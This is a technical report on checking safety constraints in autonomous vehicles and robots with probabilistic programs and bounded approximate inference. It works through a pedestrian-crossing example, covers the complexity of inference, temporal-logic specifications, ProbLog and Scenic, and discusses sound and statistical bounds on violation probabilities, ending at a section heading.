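# Checking Safety Constraints in Autonomous Systems with Probabilistic Programs and Bounded Approximate Inference

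## Probabilistic programs and the question a safety check asks

A probabilistic program is a computer program that draws some of its values at random and can take observations into account. It describes a partly known situation, such as the traffic around a car, by defining a probability distribution over the ways that situation could be. Statisticians use such programs to fit models to data. Engineers who build self-driving cars, drones and robots can also use them to work out, before the machine acts, how likely the action is to end badly.

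The program simulates the surroundings and the planned action, then tests a safety constraint, a true-or-false condition on the machine's behaviour, such as keeping a minimum distance from every pedestrian. The violation probability is the probability, under the program and given the sensor data, that the plan breaks the constraint. The machine may go ahead if this probability does not exceed a risk threshold set by its designers. For many realistic programs, no computer can calculate the violation probability exactly in the time available. An approximation is of little use for a safety decision unless one knows how far off it might be.

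### Drawing, observing and asking

Almost every programming language can produce random numbers. But as van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, most lack a way to condition, which means marking the values that are already known and having the computer work out what they imply about the rest. *Programming Reactive Probabilistic Applications*, by Baudart, Mandel and colleagues, describes a common design with three constructs. The construct `sample` draws a value from a distribution, `observe` takes a sensor reading and scores how well the current run agrees with it, and `infer` returns the distribution of the program's output given all the observations. In one of the paper's examples, a robot cannot see its own position. At each step the program draws a new position near the last one, observes a noisy radar reading of that position,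 and infers where the robot probably is.

That last step is called inference, and it means computing, exactly or approximately, the distribution that a probabilistic program defines given the observations. It is easiest to picture as rejection, which involves running the program many times, discarding every run that contradicts an observation, and counting outcomes among the remaining runs. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) uses this picture to define the meaning of `observe`, although practical systems use faster methods.

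When an observation fails, it rejects the whole run. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) illustrates this with a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel: if someone throws a fair die until it shows a 6, and every throw comes up even, how many throws did it take on average? The answer is 1.5, though it is tempting to say 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. A single odd number rejects the entire run, and long runs have more chances to produce one, so the remaining runs are mostly short. Only 27% of participants in an online survey chose the correct answer. Writing the puzzle as a program, with an `observe` inside a loop, leaves only one way to read it. In a vehicle, too, an observation made now keeps or discards complete histories, so it also changes the probability of what happened earlier.

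### A pedestrian at a crossing

In the example used from here on, a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is present with probability 0.1. If a pedestrian is present, the car's detector misses them with probability 0.05. If the crossing is empty, the detector raises a false alarm with probability 0.02. The car brakes only if the detector reports someone. Braking always prevents a collision, but if the car does not brake and a pedestrian is present, it hits them with probability 0.3. The safety constraint is that the car hits nobody, and the risk threshold is 0.001.

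Suppose the detector has taken one reading and stayed silent. Should the car drive on? As a program, with `Bernoulli(p)` standing for a draw that comes out true with probability p, the question looks like this:

```
pedestrian = sample(Bernoulli(0.1))
report     = sample(Bernoulli(0.95 if pedestrian else 0.02))
observe(report == false)
brake      = report
hit        = sample(Bernoulli(0.3 if pedestrian and not brake else 0))
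return hit
```

Each run of the program is one possible world. *Probabilistic Safety Programs* (Kapoor, Dey and Shah, 2016) similarly describes a run as drawing a sample from the "distribution of plausible worlds" and then testing whether the safety conditions hold in it. The crossing has only five possible worlds, so the table below lists them all. The third column gives the probability of each world before the car reads the detector, and the last column gives it after a silent reading.

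| Pedestrian and detector | Outcome | Before the reading | After a silent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, reported | Car brakes | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0 |
| Present, missed | Hit | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015 | 0.00169 |
| Present, missed | Near miss | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.0035 | 0.00395 |
| Absent, false alarm | Car brakes for nothing | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0 |
| Absent, silent | Car drives on | 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 | 0.99436 |

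The silent reading rules out the two worlds in which the detector reports something. The other three have a combined probability of 0.0015 + 0.0035 + 0.882 = 0.887. Dividing each probability by 0.887 makes them add up to 1 again, and the violation probability is then 0.0015 / 0.887, or about 0.00169. That is above the threshold of 0.001, so the check does not allow the car to drive on.

This is Bayes' rule at work:

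P(world | observation) = P(observation | world) × P(world) / P(observation)

P(world) is the prior, the probability of that world before the observation. P(observation | world) is the likelihood, which measures how well that world predicts the observation. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over unknown quantities after conditioning on the observations. For the pedestrian, the prior is 0.1, the likelihood of silence is 0.05, and the posterior is 0.1 × 0.05 / 0.887, or about 0.0056. Multiplying by 0.3, the chance that an unbraked car hits a pedestrian who is there, gives 0.00169 again.

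Silence cuts the chance of a pedestrian from one in ten to about one in 180, but the car is still not allowed to proceed. Under the rule "brake only on a report", a silent reading makes a collision slightly more likely than it was before the detector reported anything. Averaged over all readings, the rule leads to a hit with probability 0.0015, but that average includes cases in which the car brakes, and silence rules out exactly those cases. A safety check at the crossing needs the probability conditional on silence, because the car already has the silent reading.

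Rejection would give the same number. Out of a million runs, about 113,000 contain a report and are discarded, and about 1,500 of the remaining 887,000 end in a hit. A less wasteful method keeps every run and gives it a weight. As *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* explains, `observe` can multiply the weight of the current run by the probability of the observed value, instead of drawing a value and discarding the run if it doesn't match. At the crossing, a run with a pedestrian gets weight 0.05 and a run without one gets weight 0.98. A million runs then contain about 100,000 with a pedestrian, and some 30,000 of these end in a hit, with a total weight of 30,000 × 0.05 = 1,500. The total weight of all the runs is 887,000, so the ratio is the same as before.

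If the detector takes a second reading, also silent and with errors independent of the first, the program draws and observes one more report. The detector would now have to miss a pedestrian twice, so the weight of the worlds with a pedestrian falls to 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025, while the weight of the worlds without one is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.86436. The posterior probability of a pedestrian is 0.00025 / 0.86461, or about 0.00029, and the violation probability is about 0.000087. Each silent reading divides the odds of a pedestrian by 0.98 / 0.05, or nearly 20, so the second reading is enough to move the plan from well above the risk limit to well below it.

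### Inference error and model error

The figure of 0.000087 can mislead in two quite different ways.

Inference error is the gap between the probability that a computer calculates and the one that the program defines. Calculating the crossing example by hand introduces only rounding error. Suppose the car instead uses rejection sampling to estimate the violation probability after one silent reading, and stops once it has kept 1,000 runs. Those runs will contain 1.7 hits on average. But about half of all such batches will contain no hits or only one, giving an estimate of at most 0.001, so the check will pass an action that the exact probability would forbid.

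Model error is the difference between the program and how the world behaves. The calculation for two silent readings assumed that the detector's mistakes are independent. But a parked van that hides a pedestrian from the first reading probably hides them from the second too. In the extreme case, where a miss always repeats, the second reading adds almost no information and the true violation probability is still about 0.0017. The car is then about twenty times more likely to hit someone than the calculated 0.000087, even though the arithmetic is correct.

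Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford University, draws the same distinction between model error and inference error in the Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*. If the model leaves out the black ice on the road, no method of reasoning about that model will produce a safe decision. A model that includes the ice can still lead to an unsafe decision if the reasoning goes wrong. Ermon gives the example of a car that cuts into the lane with probability 0.1 when the computer calculates 0.01, and warns that "you might end up making a fatal decision". More computation or a better algorithm can reduce inference error, but neither corrects the model. Bounds on inference likewise cover only inference error, which is easy to forget when a check prints a probability to six decimal places.

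### Why the probability is hard to compute

The crossing was easy to compute because it has only five worlds. Thirty yes-or-no draws give more than a billion, and each further draw doubles the number. This makes the denominator in Bayes' rule, P(observation), hard to compute, because it is a sum over every world that agrees with the observation. When the unknown quantities are continuous, such as positions and speeds, the sum becomes an integral. Van de Meent and colleagues work through an example, a coin of unknown bias, in which the integral has a simple formula, but they warn that such a formula usually isn't available.

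A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the sum in general, because a probabilistic program can encode a logic puzzle. For any formula built from n true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", a program can set each variable by tossing a fair coin and return the value of the formula. The probability that it returns true is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, divided by 2 to the power n, so computing this probability exactly would also give the number of satisfying assignments. Counting these assignments is the standard example of a #P-hard problem, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions. Complexity theorists believe such problems are even harder than finding a single solution. Exact inference can also be reduced to counting. *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2020) turns it into a weighted form of counting, which is practical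 when the program has enough structure.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem tractable in general. Their result concerns conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of random variables and their dependencies. Simple probabilistic programs can express these networks. As Kwisthout states in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error below 1/2 unless P = NP. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and hardly any complexity theorist believes that P = NP.) Answering 0.5 to every question already guarantees an absolute error of at most 1/2, so the theorem rules out any better guarantee. It holds even with a single observed variable.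 It also covers relative error, where the estimate must lie within a given factor of the truth, since that is a stricter requirement.

Huggins (2013) notes in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the hardness result also applies to randomised algorithms that need only be accurate with high probability, under a slightly different assumption that complexity theorists also consider safe.

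A small addition to the coin-tossing program for a formula with n variables shows where the difficulty comes from. The new program also tosses 2n more coins and sets a flag if they all come up heads. It then conditions on the formula being true or the flag being set, and the query is the probability that the formula is true. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the answer is 0. If at least one does, the formula is true with probability at least 1 in 2^n, which is much larger than the flag's 1 in 2^2n, so the answer is nearly 1. For large n, an estimate that is reliably off by less than 1/2 would distinguish the two cases and so solve the original NP-complete problem of deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

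The observation in that program is extraordinarily rare, and sampling fails when observations are rare. Without conditioning, one can estimate a probability to a fixed absolute error by running the program repeatedly, and the number of runs depends on the accuracy wanted, not on the program's size. Kwisthout explains that with conditioning, rejection still works if the observation is not too unlikely. At the crossing, rejection keeps 88.7% of runs after one silent reading. But if a run agrees with each of fifty sensor readings with probability 0.9, only about one run in 200 agrees with all fifty, and a real vehicle collects far more than fifty readings.

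Safety checks are also difficult because the probability they estimate should be small. A fixed absolute error of 0.01 is easy to reach but useless against a threshold of 0.001. For a fixed relative error, Dagum and Chavez (1993) show in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that the standard bound on the number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the probability being estimated. In the crossing program, a silent reading followed by a hit has probability 0.0015, and two silent readings followed by a hit have probability 0.000075, so the second case takes twenty times as many runs. They also point out that the bound is circular in that one must already know roughly how small the probability is to know how many runs are enough.

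Inference is harder still in programs that mix yes-or-no events with continuous quantities, as most programs about vehicles do. When all the variables are discrete and the network has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, exact inference takes linear time. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that when a loop-free network contains both binary and Gaussian variables (those that follow a bell curve), exact inference is NP-hard, and so is any approximation with absolute error below 0.5.

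A particular safety check may still be feasible, because the theorems concern the worst case and inference is quick on broad classes of programs. Dagum and Luby themselves found one such class. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997) restates the hardness result as one about networks that may contain extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins describes the positive half of that work, which is that a randomised algorithm can approximate the answer in polynomial time if the probability of each value of a variable does not change too drastically with the values it depends on. Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard. Safety constraints are usually deterministic. Once the positions are fixed, the test "is the distance at least two metres?" comes out true with probability 0 or 1, so a typical safety program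 falls outside the class that Dagum and Luby found.

### Certificates of accuracy

This was roughly the situation when Ermon proposed a project on inference for autonomous agents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, funded the project with $250,000 from its grant programme. The programme began in 2015 with 37 research teams and about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

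The project's abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023), describes weaknesses in both main approaches to inference. Exact methods, which break a problem into parts, are accurate but do not scale to large models. Approximate methods scale better but usually have no formal guarantee of accuracy. Ermon wanted methods that would scale and also provide "certificates" of accuracy, just as formal verification provides a proof that a circuit or program meets its specification. In slides of the same title, Ermon (2017) proposed to do this by applying verification tools, such as solvers for logical formulas and integer optimisation, to probabilities. The early results included a sampling method built on integer programming and variational methods with guarantees. (Variational inference approximates a distribution by the closest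 member of a simpler family.) Ermon did not expect one algorithm to handle every model, and the hardness results support that view.

In 2016, Kapoor and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied the idea directly to safety constraints. They wrote the constraint and the uncertain surroundings as one program, computed the probability that a planned path was safe, and compared it with a threshold. The check was fast enough for a drone to run in flight. They called the method "fast approximate but bounded Bayesian inference", and designed the bound so that its errors would make the drone refuse some safe paths rather than accept unsafe ones.

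## Writing the environment and the constraint as a program

The crossing program tested only whether the car hit someone at a single moment. Most safety requirements cover a stretch of time, for example "stay at least one metre from every pedestrian for the next two seconds". To check one of these, the program has to follow the plan step by step.

### From a sentence to a program

Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a pavement towards a pedestrian. It plans to move forward for a second and a half and then stop, and it must stay at least one metre from the pedestrian throughout. The pedestrian's distance is unknown, and so is whether they are standing still or walking towards the robot. The program gives each unknown a distribution, takes a rangefinder reading as an observation, and then loops through the planned positions, testing the distance at each one.

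```
plan    = [0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5]         # robot's position every half second
start   = sample(Normal(6, 1))         # pedestrian's distance, in metres
walking = sample(Bernoulli(0.2))       # towards the robot, at 1 m/s
observe(4.75 from Normal(start, 0.5))  # rangefinder reading
safe = true
for i = 1 to 4:
    gap  = start - 0.5 * i * walking - plan[i]
    safe = safe and (gap >= 1)
return safe
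```

`Normal(6, 1)` is a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The rangefinder's standard deviation is half that of the prior, so its reading of 4.75 metres gets four times the weight. The posterior for the starting distance is therefore a bell curve centred on 5 metres, with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

If the pedestrian stands still, a gap of less than one metre is practically impossible. If they walk, the average gap shrinks to 4, 3, 2 and 1.5 metres over the four steps. The probability that the gap is below one metre is negligible at the first two steps, 0.013 at the third and 0.132 at the fourth. The gap never grows, so any run that fails at the third step also fails at the fourth. The pedestrian walks with probability 0.2, so the violation probability for the whole plan is 0.2 × 0.132, or about 0.026.

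A value drawn before the loop stays fixed for the whole run, while a value drawn inside the loop is replaced at every step. Kapoor and colleagues' program for avoiding another car draws that car's position and speed once, then compares its path with every planned position. If the other car is faster than expected, it is faster at every step. Their program for a drone with an uncertain battery draws a new battery level at each step, with a variance that grows over time. These draws are independent, so the battery can be flat at one step and charged at the next. Independent draws are convenient to compute, but real batteries don't behave this way, and the assumption changes the calculated risk of the whole flight.

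### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

The variable `safe` in the robot program implements "always": it starts true, and a single failure makes it false for good. "Eventually" works the other way round, starting false and becoming true at the first success. "A until B" is true if B holds at some step and A has held at every step up to and including that one, as in "keep the brake on until the crossing is clear". One loop can compute all three:

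```
always_A = true;  eventually_B = false;  A_until_B = false
for t = 1 to T:
    always_A     = always_A and A(t)
    eventually_B = eventually_B or B(t)
    A_until_B    = A_until_B or (always_A and B(t))
```

Programmers can also nest these operators. In the drone program, an inner loop checks whether the drone will fly high at any of three consecutive steps, starting with the current one. The outer loop requires a good battery whenever it will. The code expresses "if high, then good battery" as "not high, or good battery", which needs no if-statement.

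A loop checks the constraint only at the steps in the plan. If the robot's plan had stopped after one second, the violation probability would have been almost zero, although the pedestrian would still have been walking towards the robot. The plan therefore has to run long enough to end in a state that is safe to stay in.

### Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic

Engineers wrote requirements of this kind as formulas long before they wrote them as probabilistic programs. Signal Temporal Logic builds formulas from inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the gap exceeds one metre", and joins them with "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until". It assumes that the quantities are known exactly. In 2016 Sadigh and Kapoor, in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, replaced each inequality with a statement about its probability:

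P(λ(x, α) < 0) > 1 − ε

Here x is the planned state of the machine at one step, and α is an uncertain quantity, such as the location of an obstacle. The function λ is negative when the state is safe, and ε is the risk threshold for that inequality at that step. Each statement is either true or false, and the operators combine these truth values as before. Every sensor reading changes the distribution of α, so a plan can violate a formula now and satisfy it a second later.

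Sadigh and Kapoor use the logic to find plans as well as to test them. This is easiest when α follows a normal distribution and λ is a weighted sum with α as the weights. For ε = 0.05, the condition then becomes that the mean of λ plus 1.645 standard deviations must be below zero, so the machine keeps a margin in proportion to its uncertainty. In an earlier version of the work, *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015), a simulated drone learns where a ceiling is as it flies. Its first planned path goes through the ceiling because it has little data and its estimate is wrong. Later readings correct the estimate, and the drone replans in time. The 95% requirement applied to the first path too, but the probability was calculated from the mistaken estimate.

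In another of their simulations, a car is turning right at a red light while a second car approaches. The first car turns ahead of the second when the second car's speed is treated as known, but waits when the speed is uncertain.

In this logic, the negation "not safe" is true only if the machine assigns a high probability to the state being unsafe. If a state is safe with probability 0.6 and ε is 0.05, neither "safe" nor "not safe" is true, because neither probability is high enough.

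An "or" between probability requirements can also make a formula reject a safe plan. The right-turn formula requires at least one of four conditions to be probable enough on its own: the car is far enough to the left of the other car, far enough to the right, far enough ahead, or far enough behind. Suppose the other car is certainly far away but is equally likely to be in front or behind. No single condition reaches the required probability, so the formula rejects the plan even though it carries no risk. Kapoor and colleagues' car program puts the "or" inside the program and computes one probability at the end, so it would accept the plan.

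They state that their programs subsume the logic, because loops can express all of its operators. The programs can indeed contain the same operators, but one probability for a whole trajectory answers a different question from a separate threshold on each inequality. Reproducing a formula exactly takes one probability query per inequality and step. (Readers may also come across *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015), which defines a different logic under the same name.)

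### What each language allows

Four kinds of language offer different trade-offs between what one can write and what a computer can then calculate.

| Language | Loops and branches | Random quantities | Place of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Safety Programs | Fixed-length loops, no if-then-else | Exponential families only | Returned value |
| ProbLog | Logical rules, which may be recursive | Independent true-or-false facts | Query |
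| Scenic | Branching on random values only inside behaviours | Layout of a scene and actions of the agents in it | Check on each finished simulation |
| Universal languages | Any loop, branch or recursion | Any distribution the language can sample | Returned value |

Probabilistic Safety Programs, the 2016 language of Kapoor and colleagues, is based on a C-like language called PROB. They replaced PROB's open-ended loops with loops of fixed length, removed if-then-else, and allowed only distributions from exponential families. These families include the bell curve and the coin toss but not, for example, Student's t, which suits sensors with occasional large errors. These restrictions let a compiler unroll the program into a fixed network before inference starts. In their examples, the program receives the sensor data as means and variances.

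Losing if-then-else costs less than it seems to. The crossing program chose the detector's error rate according to whether a pedestrian was present. The restricted language can draw both kinds of error in advance and let logic pick the one that matters:

```
miss       ~ Bernoulli(0.05)
falseAlarm ~ Bernoulli(0.02)
report     = (pedestrian && !miss) || (!pedestrian && falseAlarm)
```

ProbLog makes this pattern the basis of the whole language. A program consists of independent facts, each with a probability, and rules that derive everything else. The complete crossing check looks like this, where `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "not":

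```
0.1  :: pedestrian.
0.05 :: miss.
0.02 :: false_alarm.
0.3  :: unlucky.
report :- pedestrian, \+miss.
report :- \+pedestrian, false_alarm.
hit    :- pedestrian, \+report, unlucky.
evidence(\+report).
query(hit).
```

The answer is again 0.00169. Dependence between events must come from a shared cause. To model a parked van that hides a pedestrian from two readings in a row, one adds a fact for the van and rules that make both readings miss the pedestrian when the van is there.

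In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) use ProbLog to compute the probability that a learning agent's driving action is safe. In one example there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards it causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Neural networks estimate the probabilities of the program's facts from camera images. Each fact is either true or false, so the program has to represent a distance as a category such as "obstacle in front".

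*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is a language for describing traffic scenes to a simulator. A phrase like "left of the kerb by half a metre" is valid code, and the language accounts for the car's width and heading when computing its position. In this example, a pedestrian waits until the car is near and then steps out. `CrossRoad` stands for a behaviour defined elsewhere, and `ego` is the car under test.

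```
behavior StepOut():
    trigger = Range(8, 15)
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    do CrossRoad()

ego  = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
van  = new Car left of spot by 0.4
new Pedestrian on visible sidewalk, with behavior StepOut
```

At each time step, Scenic sends the agents' actions to the simulator and reads back where everything is. The simulator can model physics and sensors much more realistically than a few lines of arithmetic can, but it is a black box, so estimating a violation probability means running many simulations. To make sampling efficient, Fremont and colleagues forbid branching on random values outside behaviours.

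Scenic is under active development. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists its latest release as May 7, 2026 and carries files for version 3.1.1. According to Scenic's release notes, visibility checks since version 3 trace rays through the scene to determine whether one object hides another. A scenario can therefore represent a van that blocks the view. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses Scenic and combines simulations with formal proofs to check an emergency braking system and a drone.

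Universal languages, such as Pyro, Gen and WebPPL, add probability to general-purpose programming. The number of random draws can itself be random, as in this function for the number of pedestrians behind the van:

```
def count():
    if sample(Bernoulli(0.3)): return 1 + count()
    else: return 0
```

No fixed network can represent every run of this function, because the number of pedestrians has no upper limit. A programmer can cut the count off at five, but this leaves out runs with a total probability of 0.3 to the power 6, or about 0.0007, which is not small against a threshold of 0.001. Counting those runs as violations ensures that the cut-off doesn't make the estimated probability of a violation too low, and raising the cut-off to ten reduces the extra probability to about 0.000002. The restricted languages are usually the better choice for a safety check unless some feature of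 the problem has no limit, because their restrictions make fast or exact inference possible.

### Assuming safety instead of measuring it

Changing `return safe` to `observe(safe)` in the robot program makes the check useless. The computer then discards every run in which the robot gets too close, so the violation probability among the remaining runs is zero. The mistake also distorts the robot's other beliefs. The probability that the pedestrian is walking drops from 0.2 to 0.178, because the pedestrian was walking in every discarded run.

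In Scenic, it is easy to write the safety constraint as an observation by mistake, because the keyword for an observation is `require`. Fremont and colleagues explain that Scenic rejects any simulation that breaks a required condition and samples a new one, so a line such as `require always (distance from ego to van) > 1` restricts the scenarios, even though it looks like a safety requirement. Version 3 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic after `require`, which makes it even more tempting to put the specification there. The variant `require[0.5]` makes a condition hold with at least probability 0.5, so it also shapes the scenarios and does not measure safety. The constraint belongs in a separate check on the finished simulation, which is how Vin and colleagues handle it.

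Behaviours can introduce the same mistake less visibly. Scenic's lane-following behaviour can require that the car is on the road. If a car swerves onto the shoulder to avoid a collision and then tries to resume lane following, this condition fails and Scenic rejects the simulation by default. The statistics can therefore omit emergency manoeuvres. Programmers can prevent this by catching the error and specifying how the car should return to the road. Counting the rejected simulations and checking why they failed is also useful.

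Conditioning on safety is appropriate for choosing actions. *Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis as Probabilistic Inference* (2021) treats the search for a plan that meets a temporal requirement as an inference problem. Yang and colleagues use the same ProbLog program to measure risk and to choose safer actions. They measure an action's risk by querying `safe` with the action as evidence. Using `safe` as evidence instead gives a safer distribution over actions, but doesn't measure risk.

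### A threshold for each step or for the whole trip

Suppose the violation probability is 0.01 at each of ten steps. The risk for the whole trip depends on how the violations are related. If one cause breaks the constraint at every step or at none, the trip's risk is also 0.01. If the steps are independent, it is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096. It can't exceed 0.1 in any case, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound).

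Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic sets its thresholds per step, which can be a weak guarantee over a whole plan. The drone under the ceiling plans 20 steps ahead, each 0.03 seconds long, with an allowed risk of 0.05 per step. The union bound on the risk over the full 0.6 seconds is therefore 1, which guarantees nothing. If the steps were independent, the risk could be as high as 0.64. The actual risk is probably much lower, because the errors in the drone's estimate of the ceiling are closely related from one step to the next, but the formula does not limit it. Halving the time step would also double the number of tests and the sum of the allowed risks, even though the flight is the same.

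If the requirement concerns the whole trip, the simplest remedy is to combine the steps inside the program, as the robot program does, and compare one probability with one threshold. Another is to divide the threshold among the steps, so that a trip limit of 0.01 becomes 0.001 for each of ten steps. This keeps the trip within its limit however the risks at different steps depend on each other, but it can rule out acceptable plans. The robot's per-step probabilities add up to 0.029, only slightly more than the true trip probability of 0.026, because nearly all the risk lies in the last step. When many steps share one cause, the sum overstates the risk by much more.

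### Choices without a probability

Some uncertain quantities, such as a detector's error rate, have measurable frequencies, but a choice that another driver makes freely may not. If the programmer has to guess how likely that choice is, the guess can determine whether the check allows the plan. Suppose the plan has a violation probability of 0.0002 if an oncoming driver yields and 0.02 if they don't, and the risk threshold is 0.001. If the programmer guesses that drivers fail to yield 3% of the time, the overall probability is about 0.0008 and the check allows the plan. If the guess is 5%, the overall probability is about 0.0012 and the check refuses the plan.

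Scenic's `do choose` statement is a convenient way to write such guesses. It can, for example, make a driver who runs a red light twice as likely as either a jaywalker or a parked car. These weights are harmless when used to generate varied tests, but not when treated as estimates of real frequencies. The resulting probabilities can also change unnoticed. Where a road has no room for a parked car, Scenic drops that option, and the probability of the red-light runner rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

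The alternative is nondeterminism, which lists the options without giving them probabilities. The program then defines a set of distributions, one for each way of making the choices, and the violation probability becomes a range. For the oncoming driver, that range is 0.0002 to 0.02. A cautious check compares the upper end with the threshold and rejects the plan. OpenSCENARIO 2.0, ASAM's standard for describing driving scenarios, leaves choices open in a similar way. Its chapter *7.6 Semantics* defines a scenario as a set of acceptable courses of events and does not prescribe how a tool should pick among them.

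The programmer also has to specify what the other agent knows when it chooses. Suppose a car picks the left or right lane by tossing a coin, and a pedestrian steps into one of them. If the pedestrian chooses first, the probability that both end up in the same lane is 1/2, whichever lane the pedestrian picks. If the pedestrian chooses after seeing the car's move, the worst-case probability is 1.

Assuming the worst case can make a check useless, since an oncoming driver could always swerve into the car and no plan would pass. Sadigh and Kapoor reject worst-case models of the environment as too conservative for this reason. A reasonable compromise is to limit drivers to plausible actions, use probabilities for quantities with data behind them, and take the worst case over the rest. Where data are thin, a range such as "between 1% and 5% fail to yield" also works, and the plan in the oncoming-driver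 case fails at the upper end of that range.

Scenic supports a search for dangerous parameter values through external parameters, which need not have a fixed distribution. A connected tool, VerifAI, picks their values, using the results of earlier simulations to select values likely to cause failures. A failure found this way proves that a dangerous choice of values exists, but finding none does not prove that the worst case is safe. The share of simulations that fail is not a violation probability, because the search is biased towards failures.

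## Choosing the kind of bound a safety decision needs

For the robot on the pavement, a few lines of arithmetic gave a violation probability of 0.026. For a larger program, suppose inference produces only a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the violation probability p, and the risk threshold is τ. The check then has three possible results:

- If U ≤ τ, it allows the action.
- If L > τ, it rejects the action.
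- Otherwise the bounds are too far apart to decide, and the machine either computes further or falls back to a safe action.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three answers ("yes", "no" and "unknown") for statistical model checking, which estimates how likely an event is by simulating a system many times.

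A rejection and an undecided result both stop the action for the moment, but more computation can change only the undecided one. At the crossing, a car that runs out of time to decide can brake. Other machines need a fallback prepared in advance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that switching off the controller of a moving car is itself dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

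A single estimate cannot replace the two bounds. The estimated risk is 0 after 100 simulated runs without a violation, and still 0 after 10,000. But at 95% confidence, 100 such runs show only that the risk is below about 0.03, while 10,000 show that it is below about 0.0003. If the threshold is 0.001, the check should allow the action only after the 10,000 runs.

### Three guarantees

Inference methods differ in what they promise about the gap between the estimate, written p̂, and the true p.

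| Guarantee | Promise | Upper bound for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | p̂ approaches p as computation grows | None at any finite time |
| (ε, δ) | After a stated amount of work, p̂ is within ε of p, except with probability at most δ | p̂ + ε |
| Sound bound | L ≤ p ≤ U, with no chance of sampling error | U |

Markov chain Monte Carlo explores the posterior by a random walk and usually has an asymptotic guarantee. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) note in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* that the walk eventually reaches the right distribution, but that the user doesn't know how long to run it.

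An iterative estimate can almost stop changing while it is still far from the true value. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small example in which the true probability of reaching a certain state is 0.75. PRISM and Storm, two model checkers that improve an estimate step by step and stop when it barely changes, both returned 0.7248 with the precision set to 0.000001. The error was about 25,000 times the chosen precision. The method approaches the answer from below, so if the state were a collision, the estimate would understate the risk. The remedy is to run a second sequence that approaches from above and to stop only when the two nearly meet. In this example that took about 300,000 steps but gave the correct answer.

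A finite-time guarantee can also be too weak to use. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) cites a worst-case bound on the number of steps the one-sided method needs for a class of games. The bound is doubly exponential in the number of states, so for ten states it could be a number like 2^(2^10), which has more than 300 digits.

An (ε, δ) guarantee states how much work is enough, and leaves a small chance of an unlucky sample. Plain simulation has such a guarantee, and Marion, Mathews and Schmidler (2018), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Sequential Monte Carlo Estimators*, prove one for sequential Monte Carlo. A sound bound removes the element of luck. Beutner and colleagues compute sound bounds by running a program on intervals instead of single numbers. Soundness alone does not make a bound useful, though, since 1 is a sound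 upper bound on every probability. (Budde and colleagues use the word differently: they call a statistical method sound if its intervals contain the truth at least as often as promised. That is an (ε, δ) guarantee.)

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which checks the system against the other two. In the safety checks this report describes, the program is the world model, the constraint is the specification, and inference is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated tools that search for failures. Level 6 is inference with an asymptotic guarantee, which would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 7 starts where failures seem most likely. Level 8 adds a formula for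 how much remains uncovered after a finite time. A sound bound on the probability of failure reaches level 9, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to check. An (ε, δ) guarantee fits best at level 8, but only loosely, because the paper defines that level by coverage rather than the chance of error.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Testing cannot show that no failures remain, and at level 6 the user must decide without knowing how much the verifier has missed. Elsewhere in the paper, their definition of a guaranteed safe system is more lenient and accepts an asymptotic guarantee. A car that must decide within a fraction of a second needs the stricter standard, because only levels 8 and above provide a value of U to compare with the threshold.

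### How many runs plain simulation needs

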